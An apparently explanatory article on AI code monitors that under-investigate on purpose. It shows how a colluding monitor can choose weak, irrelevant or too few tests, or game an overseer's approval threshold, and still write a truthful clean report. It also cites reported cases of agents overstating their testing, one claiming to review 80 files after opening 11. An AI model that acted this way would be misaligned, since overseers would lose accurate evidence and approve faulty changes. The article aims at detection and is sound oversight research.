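# How an untrusted AI monitor can investigate too little, and how to detect it

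## What an AI monitor that can run tests does, and how it can investigate too little

An AI monitor is an AI model that reviews another AI's work and reports whether it found a problem. Software companies use monitors because coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands on their own, produce more code than people can thoroughly check. When an agent proposes a change to a program, the monitor receives a diff (the list of lines the agent added and removed) and sometimes a transcript of everything the agent did. It looks for mistakes or deliberate harm and reports to the overseer, the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the change.

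Some monitors can run the changed program on different inputs as well as read the code, and they often choose what to test. A clean report, in which the monitor states that its tests revealed no problem, is then only as informative as those tests. A monitor trying to get the change approved can choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a problem and truthfully report that they revealed none.

### Why developers use monitors they do not fully trust

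A developer who worries about this could use a trusted model as the monitor, meaning one, usually weaker, that the developer considers very unlikely to deceive its overseers. But weaker models miss a lot. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 265 real code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a security flaw or, in a few cases, had failed to remove one. A model earned credit only if it explained the actual cause of the flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. On flaws that few models found, the top four still caught about half, while the other four caught at most one in five. The study did not sort its models by trustworthiness, so it does not directly measure how many more flaws a developer would miss by using a trusted one. It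 does suggest that the difference is largest for obscure flaws, which a dishonest coding agent would presumably choose.

So developers turn to untrusted monitors, which are capable enough to be useful but can't be assumed to act in good faith. For example, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's automated code reviewer and the coding agent it checks are the same underlying model with different tasks. If that model were disposed to write harmful code, the reviewer might well share the disposition. The worry is collusion, where a monitor acts to let another AI's harmful work pass, whether or not the two communicate. In experiments reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models acted to protect another model without being instructed to. That is a reason not to presume good faith, but it isn't evidence of how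 a monitor chooses tests.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but they concede that "there is no clean direct measurement of this". As a proxy, they use the share of the reviewer's comments that lead to a fix. This share is 46% for changes that the AI wrote and 53% for changes that people wrote, which they take to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective. However, the proxy covers only problems that the reviewer raised, so it misses any that the reviewer never looked for. No published experiment appears to measure whether a colluding monitor deliberately picks tests that will find nothing.

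### What running code adds to reading

Reading a code change works best when the bug is visible in the changed lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, found that the odds of detection were about 2.6 times higher for these bugs than for bugs that require knowing the project, looking at other files or checking the running program. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They describe the two additions together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from running code.

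Being able to run tests may help a monitor less than one would expect. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair bugs and found that keeping two commercial agents from running tests lowered their success rate by only 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference well within the noise. Repair is easier in one respect, since the agent starts from a description of the bug, whereas a monitor does not know whether there is one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the ability to run tests as a safeguard in itself, because a test checks a guess about what might be wrong and adds little if the guess is poor.

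Running tests also changes who controls the evidence. If a monitor only reads a transcript, the overseer already has everything the monitor saw and can give it to someone else to review. A monitor that runs tests produces part of the evidence itself, so if it skips a test, there is no result for anyone to review.

### The permissions example

Suppose a company's software gives each account the permissions for its role. Guests can read shared documents, employees can also edit them, and administrators can change other people's accounts. A coding agent rewrites the part of the program that assigns these permissions. The new code works correctly for nearly all accounts, but the few that are suspended and later restored come back with administrator permissions, whatever their role.

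The monitor runs three tests. It creates a guest account, an employee account and an administrator account, and compares the permissions the program returns for each with the list for that role. All three match, and the monitor reports that it tested these three accounts, that each received exactly the permissions of its role, and that it found no problem.

Every statement in the report is true, but the fault is still there, and a guest whose account has been suspended and restored can now change everyone else's accounts. The monitor never claimed that the change is safe or that it had tried every kind of account. The overseer infers this from the report, which is an easy mistake to make. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, participants described relying on passing tests instead of reading the code, although several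 added that this depends on the quality of the tests.

Faults of this kind also occur without any AI involved. Okta (2024), which sells login software, disclosed one in which its system could accept a login based on a stored earlier one. This could happen only if the username had 52 or more characters and several other conditions were met. Okta introduced the fault in a standard release on 23 July 2024 and found it on 30 October. Between those dates, login tests with usernames of ordinary length would have passed, no matter how many were run.

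### False verdicts, hidden results and under-investigation

A monitor could get the same change through in cruder ways. Suppose it had run a fourth test, on a restored account, and had seen the administrator permissions. It could give a false verdict by reporting that the account had the correct permissions, or it could hide the result by describing only the three passing tests. In the permissions example it does neither, because it never ran the fourth test.

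An overseer who logs the monitor's commands and their output can catch both the false verdict and the hidden result by comparing the log with the report. The log shows a failure that the monitor reported as a pass in the first case, and four tests where the report lists three in the second. Researchers have begun to automate this comparison, so far mostly for coding agents that report on their own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested reviewers on security flaws) checked 435 such reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Their automated detector caught about 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes a simpler version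 that counts the runs in which an agent claims that tests pass without having run any, and the runs in which it executes a destructive command without mentioning it.

Comparing the report with the log does not catch the monitor in the permissions example, because both list the same three passing tests. The rules that researchers use for judging reports have the same limit. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful only if there is contrary evidence or the claim goes beyond the records, so a missing test is not enough. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, has a similar rule: a later failure on hidden tests does not by itself count against an agent's report of its own testing. These rules are sensible, since someone who ran three tests and says so has not lied just because a fourth would have failed, but they only check for lying.

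In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start, using a mock client (a simple stand-in for the real program). The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung at the user's next attempt. They suggest that a faithful report would have said that the plugin had started with the stand-in and still needed to be checked in the real program. That report would have warned the user, but the plugin would still have hung.

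Lying and not looking are harder to tell apart than the permissions example suggests. If the monitor reads the changed lines, recognises the fault and then tests only ordinary accounts, its statement that it found no problem is false, but the log may show only that it opened the file. Logs can also leave out what a test covered. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when an agent runs a helper script, the usual record contains the command but none of the files the script reads or writes. An overseer may therefore know that a permissions script ran and passed without knowing which accounts it tested.

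Even with a complete log, an overseer can't tell that a test is missing without a list of the tests that should have been run. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, found a small instance of this problem at a healthcare company where AI agents had written and reviewed the software. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so the rate still looked fine when other checks returned nothing. In that case, someone could compare the report with the list of checks, but no such list exists when a monitor makes up its own tests for each change.

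### Weak, irrelevant and too few tests

A monitor under-investigates when its tests have less detection power than the case calls for, whatever the reason. Detection power is the probability that the tests would expose a given fault if it were present. The next section shows how to calculate it. Under-investigation can take three forms, and a single investigation may combine them.

A weak test examines the right thing but can easily pass even when the fault is present. In the permissions example, the monitor might restore a suspended employee account and check that the employee can still edit documents. The employee can, so the test passes, but it checks only for missing permissions and would not detect extra ones. The plugin test with the mock client was weak in the same way.

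The result of an irrelevant test has no bearing on the fault. For example, the monitor might measure how fast the permissions page loads. Running many irrelevant tests can look thorough. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the finished work to the wrong place, which none of the tests could have revealed.

In the original example, the monitor investigates too little by running too few tests. Each of its three tests is sound for the account it covers, but none covers the kind of account that matters. A hundred more tests on ordinary employees would not have helped, because the tests needed to cover a wider range of cases. The same thing happened in a database repair that Yang and colleagues examined, where two tests passed but neither covered the one type of table that the new code skipped.

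A monitor can run too few tests by stopping early. It may make a reasonable plan to test guests, employees, administrators and restored accounts, in that order, then stop after the third group because everything has passed so far. What it finds then depends on the order of the tests. Early stopping is hard to judge because every investigation has to end at some point, and a run of passing tests is an ordinary reason to stop.

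### Innocent causes that look the same

In strategic under-investigation, a monitor chooses its tests to avoid finding incriminating evidence. Most under-investigation probably has more ordinary causes, and a later section covers how common they are.

Lack of skill is the most obvious of these. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 security flaws in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. In 68% of all misses, the model had raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but had misidentified the mechanism. An investigator that makes this mistake will test the wrong thing in good faith. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among bugs that an agent failed to repair both with and without the ability to run tests. Where the agent had tested its own repair, those tests had passed at least once in 65 of 80 cases for Claude Code and in all 52 for Codex, but the official tests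 then failed. There is no reason to think that these agents left the bugs in place deliberately.

A monitor may also run few tests to save effort. Across the agents and models that Lin and colleagues compared, the average number of test runs per task ranged from 2 to almost 19. A prompt that only reminded the agent that each run has a cost lowered the average for Claude Code from 8.6 attempted runs to 6.8 on one set of bugs, and for Codex from 3.2 to 2.1. An overseer who asks a monitor to be economical should expect fewer tests and cannot conclude much from their absence.

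A monitor's instructions and set-up can also lead it to investigate too little. Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's security review plug-in as a static scan, which examines code without executing it. The plug-in found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model did in its ordinary coding tool, mostly because it reported nothing. Vague wording can have a similar effect. If the overseer asks the monitor to confirm that permissions "still work", the monitor could reasonably test only three ordinary accounts.

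In the permissions example, a colluding monitor could run the same three tests and write the same truthful report as a monitor that overlooked restored accounts, one that was trying to save money, or one that interpreted its instructions narrowly. An overseer who has only the report and its log cannot tell which of these monitors wrote it.

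## How much a clean test report proves

An overseer who can't tell why a monitor chose its tests can still work out how much a clean report should reassure them. They need the detection power of the tests and the prior, which is the probability they would assign, before any testing, that the change contains a fault.

### Updating on a clean report

Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes and 20 of them contain a fault, which makes the prior 2%. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm, so all 980 sound changes receive clean reports. If detection power is 90%, the tests expose 18 of the 20 faults and miss 2. The overseer then has 982 clean reports, 2 of them for faulty changes, so a change with a clean report still has a 0.2% chance of being faulty. If detection power is only 10%, the tests expose 2 faults and miss 18. The overseer then has 998 clean reports, which could be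 worded identically to those in the first case, but 18 of them are for faulty changes, so the chance is 1.8%.

To get the general formula, write p for the prior and d for detection power. A change is faulty and still gets a clean report with probability p(1 − d). It is sound and gets a clean report with probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the first of these by their sum:

P(fault | clean) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

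The same rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A clean report multiplies the odds by 1 − d. Tests with 90% power therefore divide the odds by ten, and tests with no power leave them unchanged. The table gives examples.

| Detection power of the tests | Chance of a fault after a clean report, starting from 2% | Chance of a fault after a clean report, starting from 20% |
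|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column applies when the overseer already has some reason to distrust the coding agent. Even after a clean report from tests with 90% power, the risk is still higher than it was for the less suspicious overseer before any testing.

Real monitors raise false alarms, which makes a clean report slightly weaker evidence than the formula implies, because fewer of the clean reports come from sound changes. The correction is usually small. If the tests wrongly flagged a fifth of all sound changes, the 0.2% in the first example would become 0.25%. An error in d changes the result far more, and d is the number a monitor influences when it picks its tests.

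### How the power of several tests combines

All three forms of under-investigation lower d. An irrelevant test has zero power, and a weak test has little. For example, checking that a restored employee can still edit documents can't detect extra permissions, so if the overseer thought missing and extra permissions equally likely, the check's power would be at most 50%.

Running too few tests is more complicated, because the power of a set depends on how much the tests overlap. Suppose that each test has its own chance of exposing the fault, and that whether one test misses it has no bearing on whether the next one does. The chance that all of them miss is then the product of their separate chances of missing:

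d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₖ)

If a fault exists, ten independent tests with 30% power each will all miss it only 2.8% of the time, so their combined power is 97%. Ten versions of the same test either all expose the fault or all miss it, so their combined power stays at 30%. If the prior risk of a fault is 2%, ten passes reduce it to about 0.06% when the tests are independent but only to 1.4% when they are copies, even though the log shows ten passing tests in both cases.

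Tests by a single investigator are rarely independent, since one misunderstanding can affect all of them. Deliberately varying the tests helps. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) describes an experiment on a text-replacement program with inserted faults. A procedure that picked test inputs as different from one another as possible reached 95% of the achievable fault detection with test sets 45% smaller than random selection needed. The experiment covered only one program, and the paper recommends trials on more.

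When language models write tests, the number of tests is also a poor guide to how many faults they catch. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests written by 11 models and compared the number of tests in each suite with the share of artificial faults the suite caught. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

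### Eleven files out of 80

Calculating d is simplest when the investigator examines only some of a fixed number of items. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports an example she heard from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had done all 80, but the user discovered that it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of a single incident, and there is no published log to confirm it.

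The agent's claim was false, so comparing it with a log would have exposed it. That still leaves the question of how much an examination of 11 files is worth. Suppose there are N files, of which r are bad, and the investigator opens n of them at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways of choosing n files from N. The investigator misses every bad file if all n come from the N − r good ones, which can happen in C(N − r, n) ways. The probability of opening at least one bad file is therefore:

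1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

An investigator that opens 11 of 80 files has a 14% chance of opening at least one bad file if one is bad, 36% if three are, and 79% if ten are. So a small sample is much more likely to catch a common problem than a rare one. For a 90% chance, the investigator would have to open 72 files if one is bad, or 43 if three are. These figures are illustrative and assume that the investigator recognises every bad file it opens. If it recognised only three in four, its chance of finding a single bad file would fall from 14% to about 10%.

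The false claim matters because it gives the overseer the wrong d. Suppose the overseer put the chance of one bad file at 20% before reading the report. If they believed the agent had opened all 80 files and would have recognised the problem, they would now put the chance at zero. If they knew the agent had opened only 11, they should put it at about 18%.

All of this depends on the choice of files being unrelated to which files are bad. Strict randomness isn't necessary. If the agent took the first 11 files in the folder, the formula would still apply as long as bad files were no more likely to come late than early. Nolan does not report how the agent chose the files.

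The formula fails for an investigator that knows which files are bad and wants to avoid them. It can choose all 11 of its files from the good ones and find nothing. With three bad files, it could open the other 77 and truthfully report that it had examined 96% of the files without finding a problem. An overseer counting files in the log would calculate a high detection power when the true figure was zero. So d depends on how the investigator chooses files as well as on what it examines, and an overseer who calculates d from the log alone is assuming that the investigator acted in good faith.

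### Code coverage

An overseer can count files, but a program usually accepts too many inputs to list, and nobody can list all the faults it might contain. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) note in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that a good set of tests detects real faults, but "the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable". Software testers therefore estimate indirectly how well a set of tests detects real faults.

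The most common estimate is code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Line coverage (or statement coverage) counts the lines that run at least once. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so a line that treats guests and employees differently needs a test for each. Standard tools measure both automatically, so an overseer can rerun the monitor's tests and get the figures without relying on the monitor.

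Coverage is most useful when it is low, because a test can't expose an error in a line it never runs. If the permissions program has a separate branch for restored accounts, the monitor's three tests on ordinary accounts never enter it, and the coverage tool marks it as untested. However, the fault might be missing code. If the coding agent left out the step that resets a restored account to its old role, the three tests could run every line in the program and still miss the fault.

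High coverage proves much less, because a test can run a line without checking its result. As *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out, tests that check nothing can reach 100% coverage. Coverage also varies little among tests written by current models. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) tried four prompts on ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Where the tests ran successfully, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of prompt and model configuration, so it could not distinguish better tests from worse ones.

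Older research on tests written by people had already cast doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and the ability to catch artificial faults. But larger test suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, and when the researchers compared suites of the same size, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate.

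### Mutation analysis

The artificial faults in that study came from mutation analysis, which measures directly whether tests notice when something is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program and introduces one small fault into each. It might replace "equal to" with "not equal to", change a number or delete a statement. Each altered copy is a mutant. The tool then runs the tests on every mutant, and a mutant counts as killed if at least one test that passed on the original program now fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, ideally leaving out mutants that behave exactly like the original. (These faults measure the tests. A later section covers faults that the overseer plants to test the monitor itself.)

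In the permissions example, one mutant might change the role the program gives restored accounts. All three of the monitor's tests would still pass, and the overseer could tell from the surviving mutant which test was missing. Coverage could have revealed the same gap if the code for restored accounts was in a separate branch. Mutation analysis can also reveal it when the tests run that code but never check the outcome.

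How well the mutation score estimates d depends on how closely mutants resemble real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, whereas faults that people insert by hand seem to be harder to detect. Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that tests that kill more mutants also detect more real faults, even after accounting for code coverage. For 73% of the faults, adding a test that exposed the fault also raised the number of mutants killed. Faults with no matching mutant included changes to a whole algorithm and deleted code, which mutants cannot imitate because they are small edits to existing lines. The missing step in the permissions program might well be one of these faults.

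Later results are less encouraging. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by whether the same tests failed and for the same reasons. Only about 10% of the mutants closely matched a real fault, and about half of the real faults had at least one close match. Zhao and colleagues also report that Papadakis and colleagues found that the link between mutation score and real-fault detection largely disappears among test sets of equal size.

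Even where mutation score and fault detection are related, an overseer should not read a mutation score of 60% as a detection power of 60%. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) reports that earlier research found the relationship is not linear, and that detection of real faults improves markedly only once the score is already high. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a method called probabilistic coupling for approximating the probability of detecting a fault, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

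A more direct approach is to run the tests on faults the project has had in the past. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents, testing the ordinary code that surrounds a language model and acts on its output. In ten widely used agents, the developers' own tests ran on average 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output, and killed 34% of the mutants there. Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes additional tests. It improved the mutation score by about 70% more than the strongest existing tool did, and line coverage by about 76% more. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, a power of 17%, while those of the best existing tool detected 2. Coverage and mutation scores ranked the tools correctly but greatly understated how much they differed in detecting real bugs.

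### When a language model writes the tests for faulty code

A monitor usually writes its tests after reading the code under review, which causes a problem that coverage can't reveal. Zhao and colleagues studied this problem using 318 Java methods (named pieces of a program that each do one job), each with a version containing a real bug and a corrected version. They asked each model to write tests twice, once after seeing the corrected code and once after seeing the buggy code. A set of tests counted as detecting the bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

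When the models had seen corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for both measures, though it was based on only 13 data points, one for each model setting. Among test sets by the same model, the correlations were weak. This seriously limits how useful the measures are to an overseer, who typically has one monitor and wants to know whether it tested a particular change properly.

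When the models had seen buggy code, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak in every comparison. A monitor is in the same situation, because the change it reviews may already contain the bug. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if they were stored in different formats. The buggy version reported them as unequal. A model that had seen this version wrote a test that expected "unequal", so the test passed despite the bug. When shown the corrected version, the same model wrote a test that expected "equal".

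Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for tests of buggy code. Mutation analysis starts from tests that pass, so it would have discarded the tests that expose the bug. When a report is clean, all the tests pass and an overseer could calculate a score, but it would measure how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, including its faults. If a mutant repaired the text comparison, the test that expected "unequal" would fail and the tool would count the mutant as killed.

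Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how much this reduces detection. They had five models write programs, kept 6,066 faulty ones that were hard to catch, and had a language model write tests for these programs. They assembled sets of tests that reached the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. Depending on the measure, these sets triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, meaning some test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. But they detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the tests usually passed despite the wrong result.

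Those rates don't apply to faults in general, because Hamidi and colleagues kept only the hardest faults for each task and model. Most of the models were also small. The gap between triggering a fault and detecting it is more informative. Part of that gap comes from the model seeing the faulty code. When the researchers hid the code and had a model work out the expected results from the task description, detection rose by around 6.6% on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%.

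Mutation scores can still be high. In the study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, the ten configurations killed between 90.2% and 96.2% of mutants on average. Human-written test sets killed 88.3%, but the comparison is inexact because the two groups of tests ran successfully on different programs. These results can't be compared directly with those of Hamidi and colleagues, because the programs and faults differ too much. But a model whose tests catch almost every change to a program may still miss a mistake that was already there when it first read the code.

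An overseer therefore needs to know where the expected results came from. A monitor could create a restored account, see that it has administrator permissions, find the line that grants them and record "administrator" as the correct answer. The log would then show a passing test of the right kind of account, but the test's detection power would be zero. In the original example, the monitor compares each account's permissions with the company's list for the account's role. If it had done the same for a restored account, the test would have failed.

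### Expected information gain

Coverage and mutation scores describe a finished set of tests. An overseer can judge a single test by its expected information gain, given everything the investigator had already done. This is how much the test should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results.

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a fault is present, the uncertainty is:

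H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is highest, at one bit, when p is 50%, and zero when the answer is certain. A test without false alarms fails with probability pd, in which case the overseer knows there is a fault and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise it passes, and the overseer has the new probability from the updating formula, here written p′. The expected gain is then:

H(p) − (1 − pd) H(p′)

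With the illustrative prior of 2%, the overseer starts with 0.141 bits of uncertainty. A test with 90% power removes 0.121 bits on average, and a test with 10% power removes 0.011. The information gained from a test also depends on the tests before it. If a program always behaves the same way, repeating a test on it adds nothing because the result is already known. In the permissions example, testing a second guest account would add very little for the same reason, but testing the first restored account could add a lot. An overseer can use the log to check how uncertain each test's result was before it ran. A series of tests that were all very unlikely to fail is a sign of low power, however long the series is.

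Agents learn little from many of the tests they run. Lin and colleagues examined 164 test runs that Claude Code made before its first edit, in tasks it went on to solve. In 84 of them, the output didn't help locate the bug, often because the environment was broken or the output was only a general message that the tests had passed. A monitor has a different question to answer, and a passing test can help it, but only if the test could have failed. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to run code only when the expected information gain exceeds the risk that the result will mislead them.

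This measure is difficult to use because someone has to say in advance which faults are possible and how likely each one is. Someone who has never thought of restored accounts would see no gain in testing one.

### Detection power against which faults?

The same difficulty affects every estimate of d, because detection power is undefined until someone states which faults the tests are supposed to expose. Given a list of possible faults, the power of a set of tests is its average chance of exposing a fault, weighted by how likely each fault is. Mutation analysis uses whatever faults the tool can generate, while Xiong and colleagues used 250 past bugs.

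In the permissions example, overseers can read the same log, make no arithmetical mistakes and still calculate very different powers, depending on which faults they list and how likely they consider each one. Suppose the monitor's three tests would certainly expose a fault affecting guests, employees or administrators, and would certainly miss one affecting restored accounts. An overseer who considers all four faults equally likely calculates a power of 75%, and a clean report lowers their estimate of the risk from 2% to 0.5%. An overseer who has never thought of restored accounts calculates a power of 100% and concludes that no risk is left. A third overseer suspects that the coding agent would put a fault where monitors seldom look, so they put nearly all the weight on restored accounts and calculate a power close to zero.

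Engineers who test computer chips face a more manageable version of this problem. They often design tests for one type of fault, where a signal is stuck at 0 or 1, and hope that the tests also expose other types, such as an unwanted connection between wires. *Worst-Case and Average-Case Analysis of n-Detection Test Sets* (2007) examines how well this works in the worst case, counting another fault as detected only if every set of tests that exposes all the stuck-signal faults would also expose it. For one small circuit with 218 possible unwanted connections, exposing every stuck-signal fault guaranteed the detection of only 83% of them. Requiring at least two different tests to expose each stuck-signal fault raised the guarantee to 100%, while another circuit needed four tests per fault to reach that level.

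The pessimistic assumption fits an untrusted monitor, which might meet every written requirement and, among the tests still allowed, choose those that miss the faults. The remedy for chips is harder to apply to software, where the faults outside the list have no fixed number or type. An overseer can still make the list longer, for instance by adding the project's past bugs and every way an account can change status. Another person can then check a statement such as "these tests would expose nine of the ten faults on this list", but could not check a bare claim of 90% detection power.

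## Why weak tests serve a monitor that wants the work cleared

Suppose a monitor wants a faulty change approved but cannot lie about its test results, because the overseer logs every test. It then has to choose tests that are unlikely to expose the fault but strong enough that the overseer will accept a clean report. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion, where one party decides what to investigate and another sees the result and makes the decision.

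### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose. She considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Before the investigation, both think this probability is 30%.

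Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 people. She does this even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

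The judge is certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits, but only barely persuaded of his guilt when she convicts. Stronger incriminating evidence would not help the prosecutor, because to get it he would have to incriminate fewer innocent people.

The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is still right in 70.

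### A monitor that wants an acquittal

A monitor that wants a change cleared faces the same problem as the prosecutor, except that it wants approval instead of a conviction. With the same numbers, 70 of 100 changes are faulty, and the overseer approves a change if the probability of a fault is at most 50%. The monitor does best with tests that never flag a sound change and expose 40 of the 70 faulty ones, a detection power of 57%. The overseer then approves the other 60 changes, half of which are faulty.

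Most changes are much less likely to be faulty. If the prior probability of a fault is 2% and the overseer approves anything below 5%, the overseer would approve the change without a report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the party choosing the investigation can't gain from providing information in such a case. A test that might expose a fault can only lower the monitor's chance of getting the change approved. If company policy requires a report anyway, the monitor can run three irrelevant tests to satisfy it.

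Now suppose the overseer approves a change only if the probability of a fault is at most 0.5%. The monitor then needs a clean report that lowers the probability from 2% to 0.5%. Writing p for the prior and t for the approval threshold, and rearranging the updating formula, the detection power it needs is:

d = 1 − t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t))

This comes to about 75%. The table gives illustrative figures for other thresholds.

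| Overseer approves if the chance of a fault is at most | Power needed, starting from 2% | Power needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 79% |
| 2% | none | 92% |
| 1% | 51% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.6% |

A monitor that wants the work cleared has no reason to test more than the approval rule requires. If the monitor exactly meets the 0.5% rule, about five of every 20 faulty changes still get through. A stricter rule lets fewer through, but if no available tests have the required power, the overseer has to reject sound changes too.

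The monitor also has to know the overseer's threshold for approval. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes the standard assumption that the prosecutor, like the judge, knows the prior probability of guilt. A monitor that did not know whether the threshold was 0.5% or 0.1% would need a test with 95% power to be sure of approval. Keeping the threshold secret might therefore lead to more testing, although a monitor that reviews thousands of changes could probably infer the threshold from the overseer's decisions.

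A more serious problem is that the calculation uses the power that the overseer believes the tests have. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor, when choosing the investigation, knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does, but a monitor that has read the code and recognised the fault knows more than the overseer. An overseer could credit the three tests in the permissions example with 75% power, which is almost exactly what the 0.5% rule requires, while the monitor knows they can't expose the fault. A strict threshold therefore offers little protection when only the monitor knows where the fault is.

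### Committing to a rule in advance

The judge in the example makes whatever decision seems best once she has seen the evidence. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) show that if she doesn't know what the other party wants or which investigations it could carry out, then in the worst case she loses the entire benefit that perfect information would have given her. They ask whether she could do better by announcing a decision rule before the other party chooses what to investigate.

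One option, called "shoot-the-agent", is to punish a poor investigation whatever its result. An overseer could reject any change that the monitor hadn't checked with the most informative tests available. This works if the overseer knows what those tests are, but otherwise it can block a lot of good work. If the test environment had no way to suspend and restore accounts, an overseer who insisted on a restored-account test would reject every change, including the sound ones.

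Bergemann and colleagues find that the best rule under this uncertainty is a quota. For example, a chief executive might decide to cut 10% of a division's staff and let the manager's evaluations determine who goes. The manager may want a larger or smaller division but can't affect its size, so he might as well design evaluations that identify the right people. Similarly, an overseer could decide to approve exactly 90 of the next 100 changes and let the monitor's reports determine which ones.

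However, the quota works only because the manager also cares about the firm's success. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the party choosing the investigation shares the decision-maker's goals, except that it prefers certain decisions regardless of the facts. That assumption could fit a monitor that likes approvals in general. But a colluding monitor wants a particular harmful change approved, and it could meet the quota by getting a sound change rejected instead.

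An overseer may also be unaware that a useful test exists. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that can hide available options, such as possible tests, but can't invent any. If the decision-maker knows what the agent is hiding, she can threaten it with the worst outcome available to her. Otherwise, the agent will reveal an extra option only if this leaves it at least as well off as staying silent. A monitor that only wants approvals would therefore mention the restored-account test only if doing so didn't reduce the chance of approval. That is hard to arrange, because the test is useful precisely when it leads to a rejection.

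### Hidden tests and complete logs

The prosecutor has to report everything he finds. But an overseer without a complete log can't rule out that the monitor ran other tests and left them out of its report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models this problem with a sender (the party that investigates) who publicly runs one experiment. The sender can then privately run more, up to a limit that it knows, and disclose only the results it likes.

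If the receiver (the party that decides) also knows the limit, the sender can easily prove that it is hiding nothing. For example, a sender that can run at most ten extra experiments can run ten that reveal nothing about the question and disclose all ten results. The receiver then knows that the sender could not have run another, and the sender does as well as if it had never been able to hide anything.

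The same is true of a test log. Suppose the monitor works in an isolated environment that allows exactly ten test runs and records each one. The overseer can be sure that the monitor didn't hide an eleventh test with a bad result, but all ten might have tested the same guest account and revealed little. Like the judge, the overseer sees the whole investigation but has no control over what it covered.

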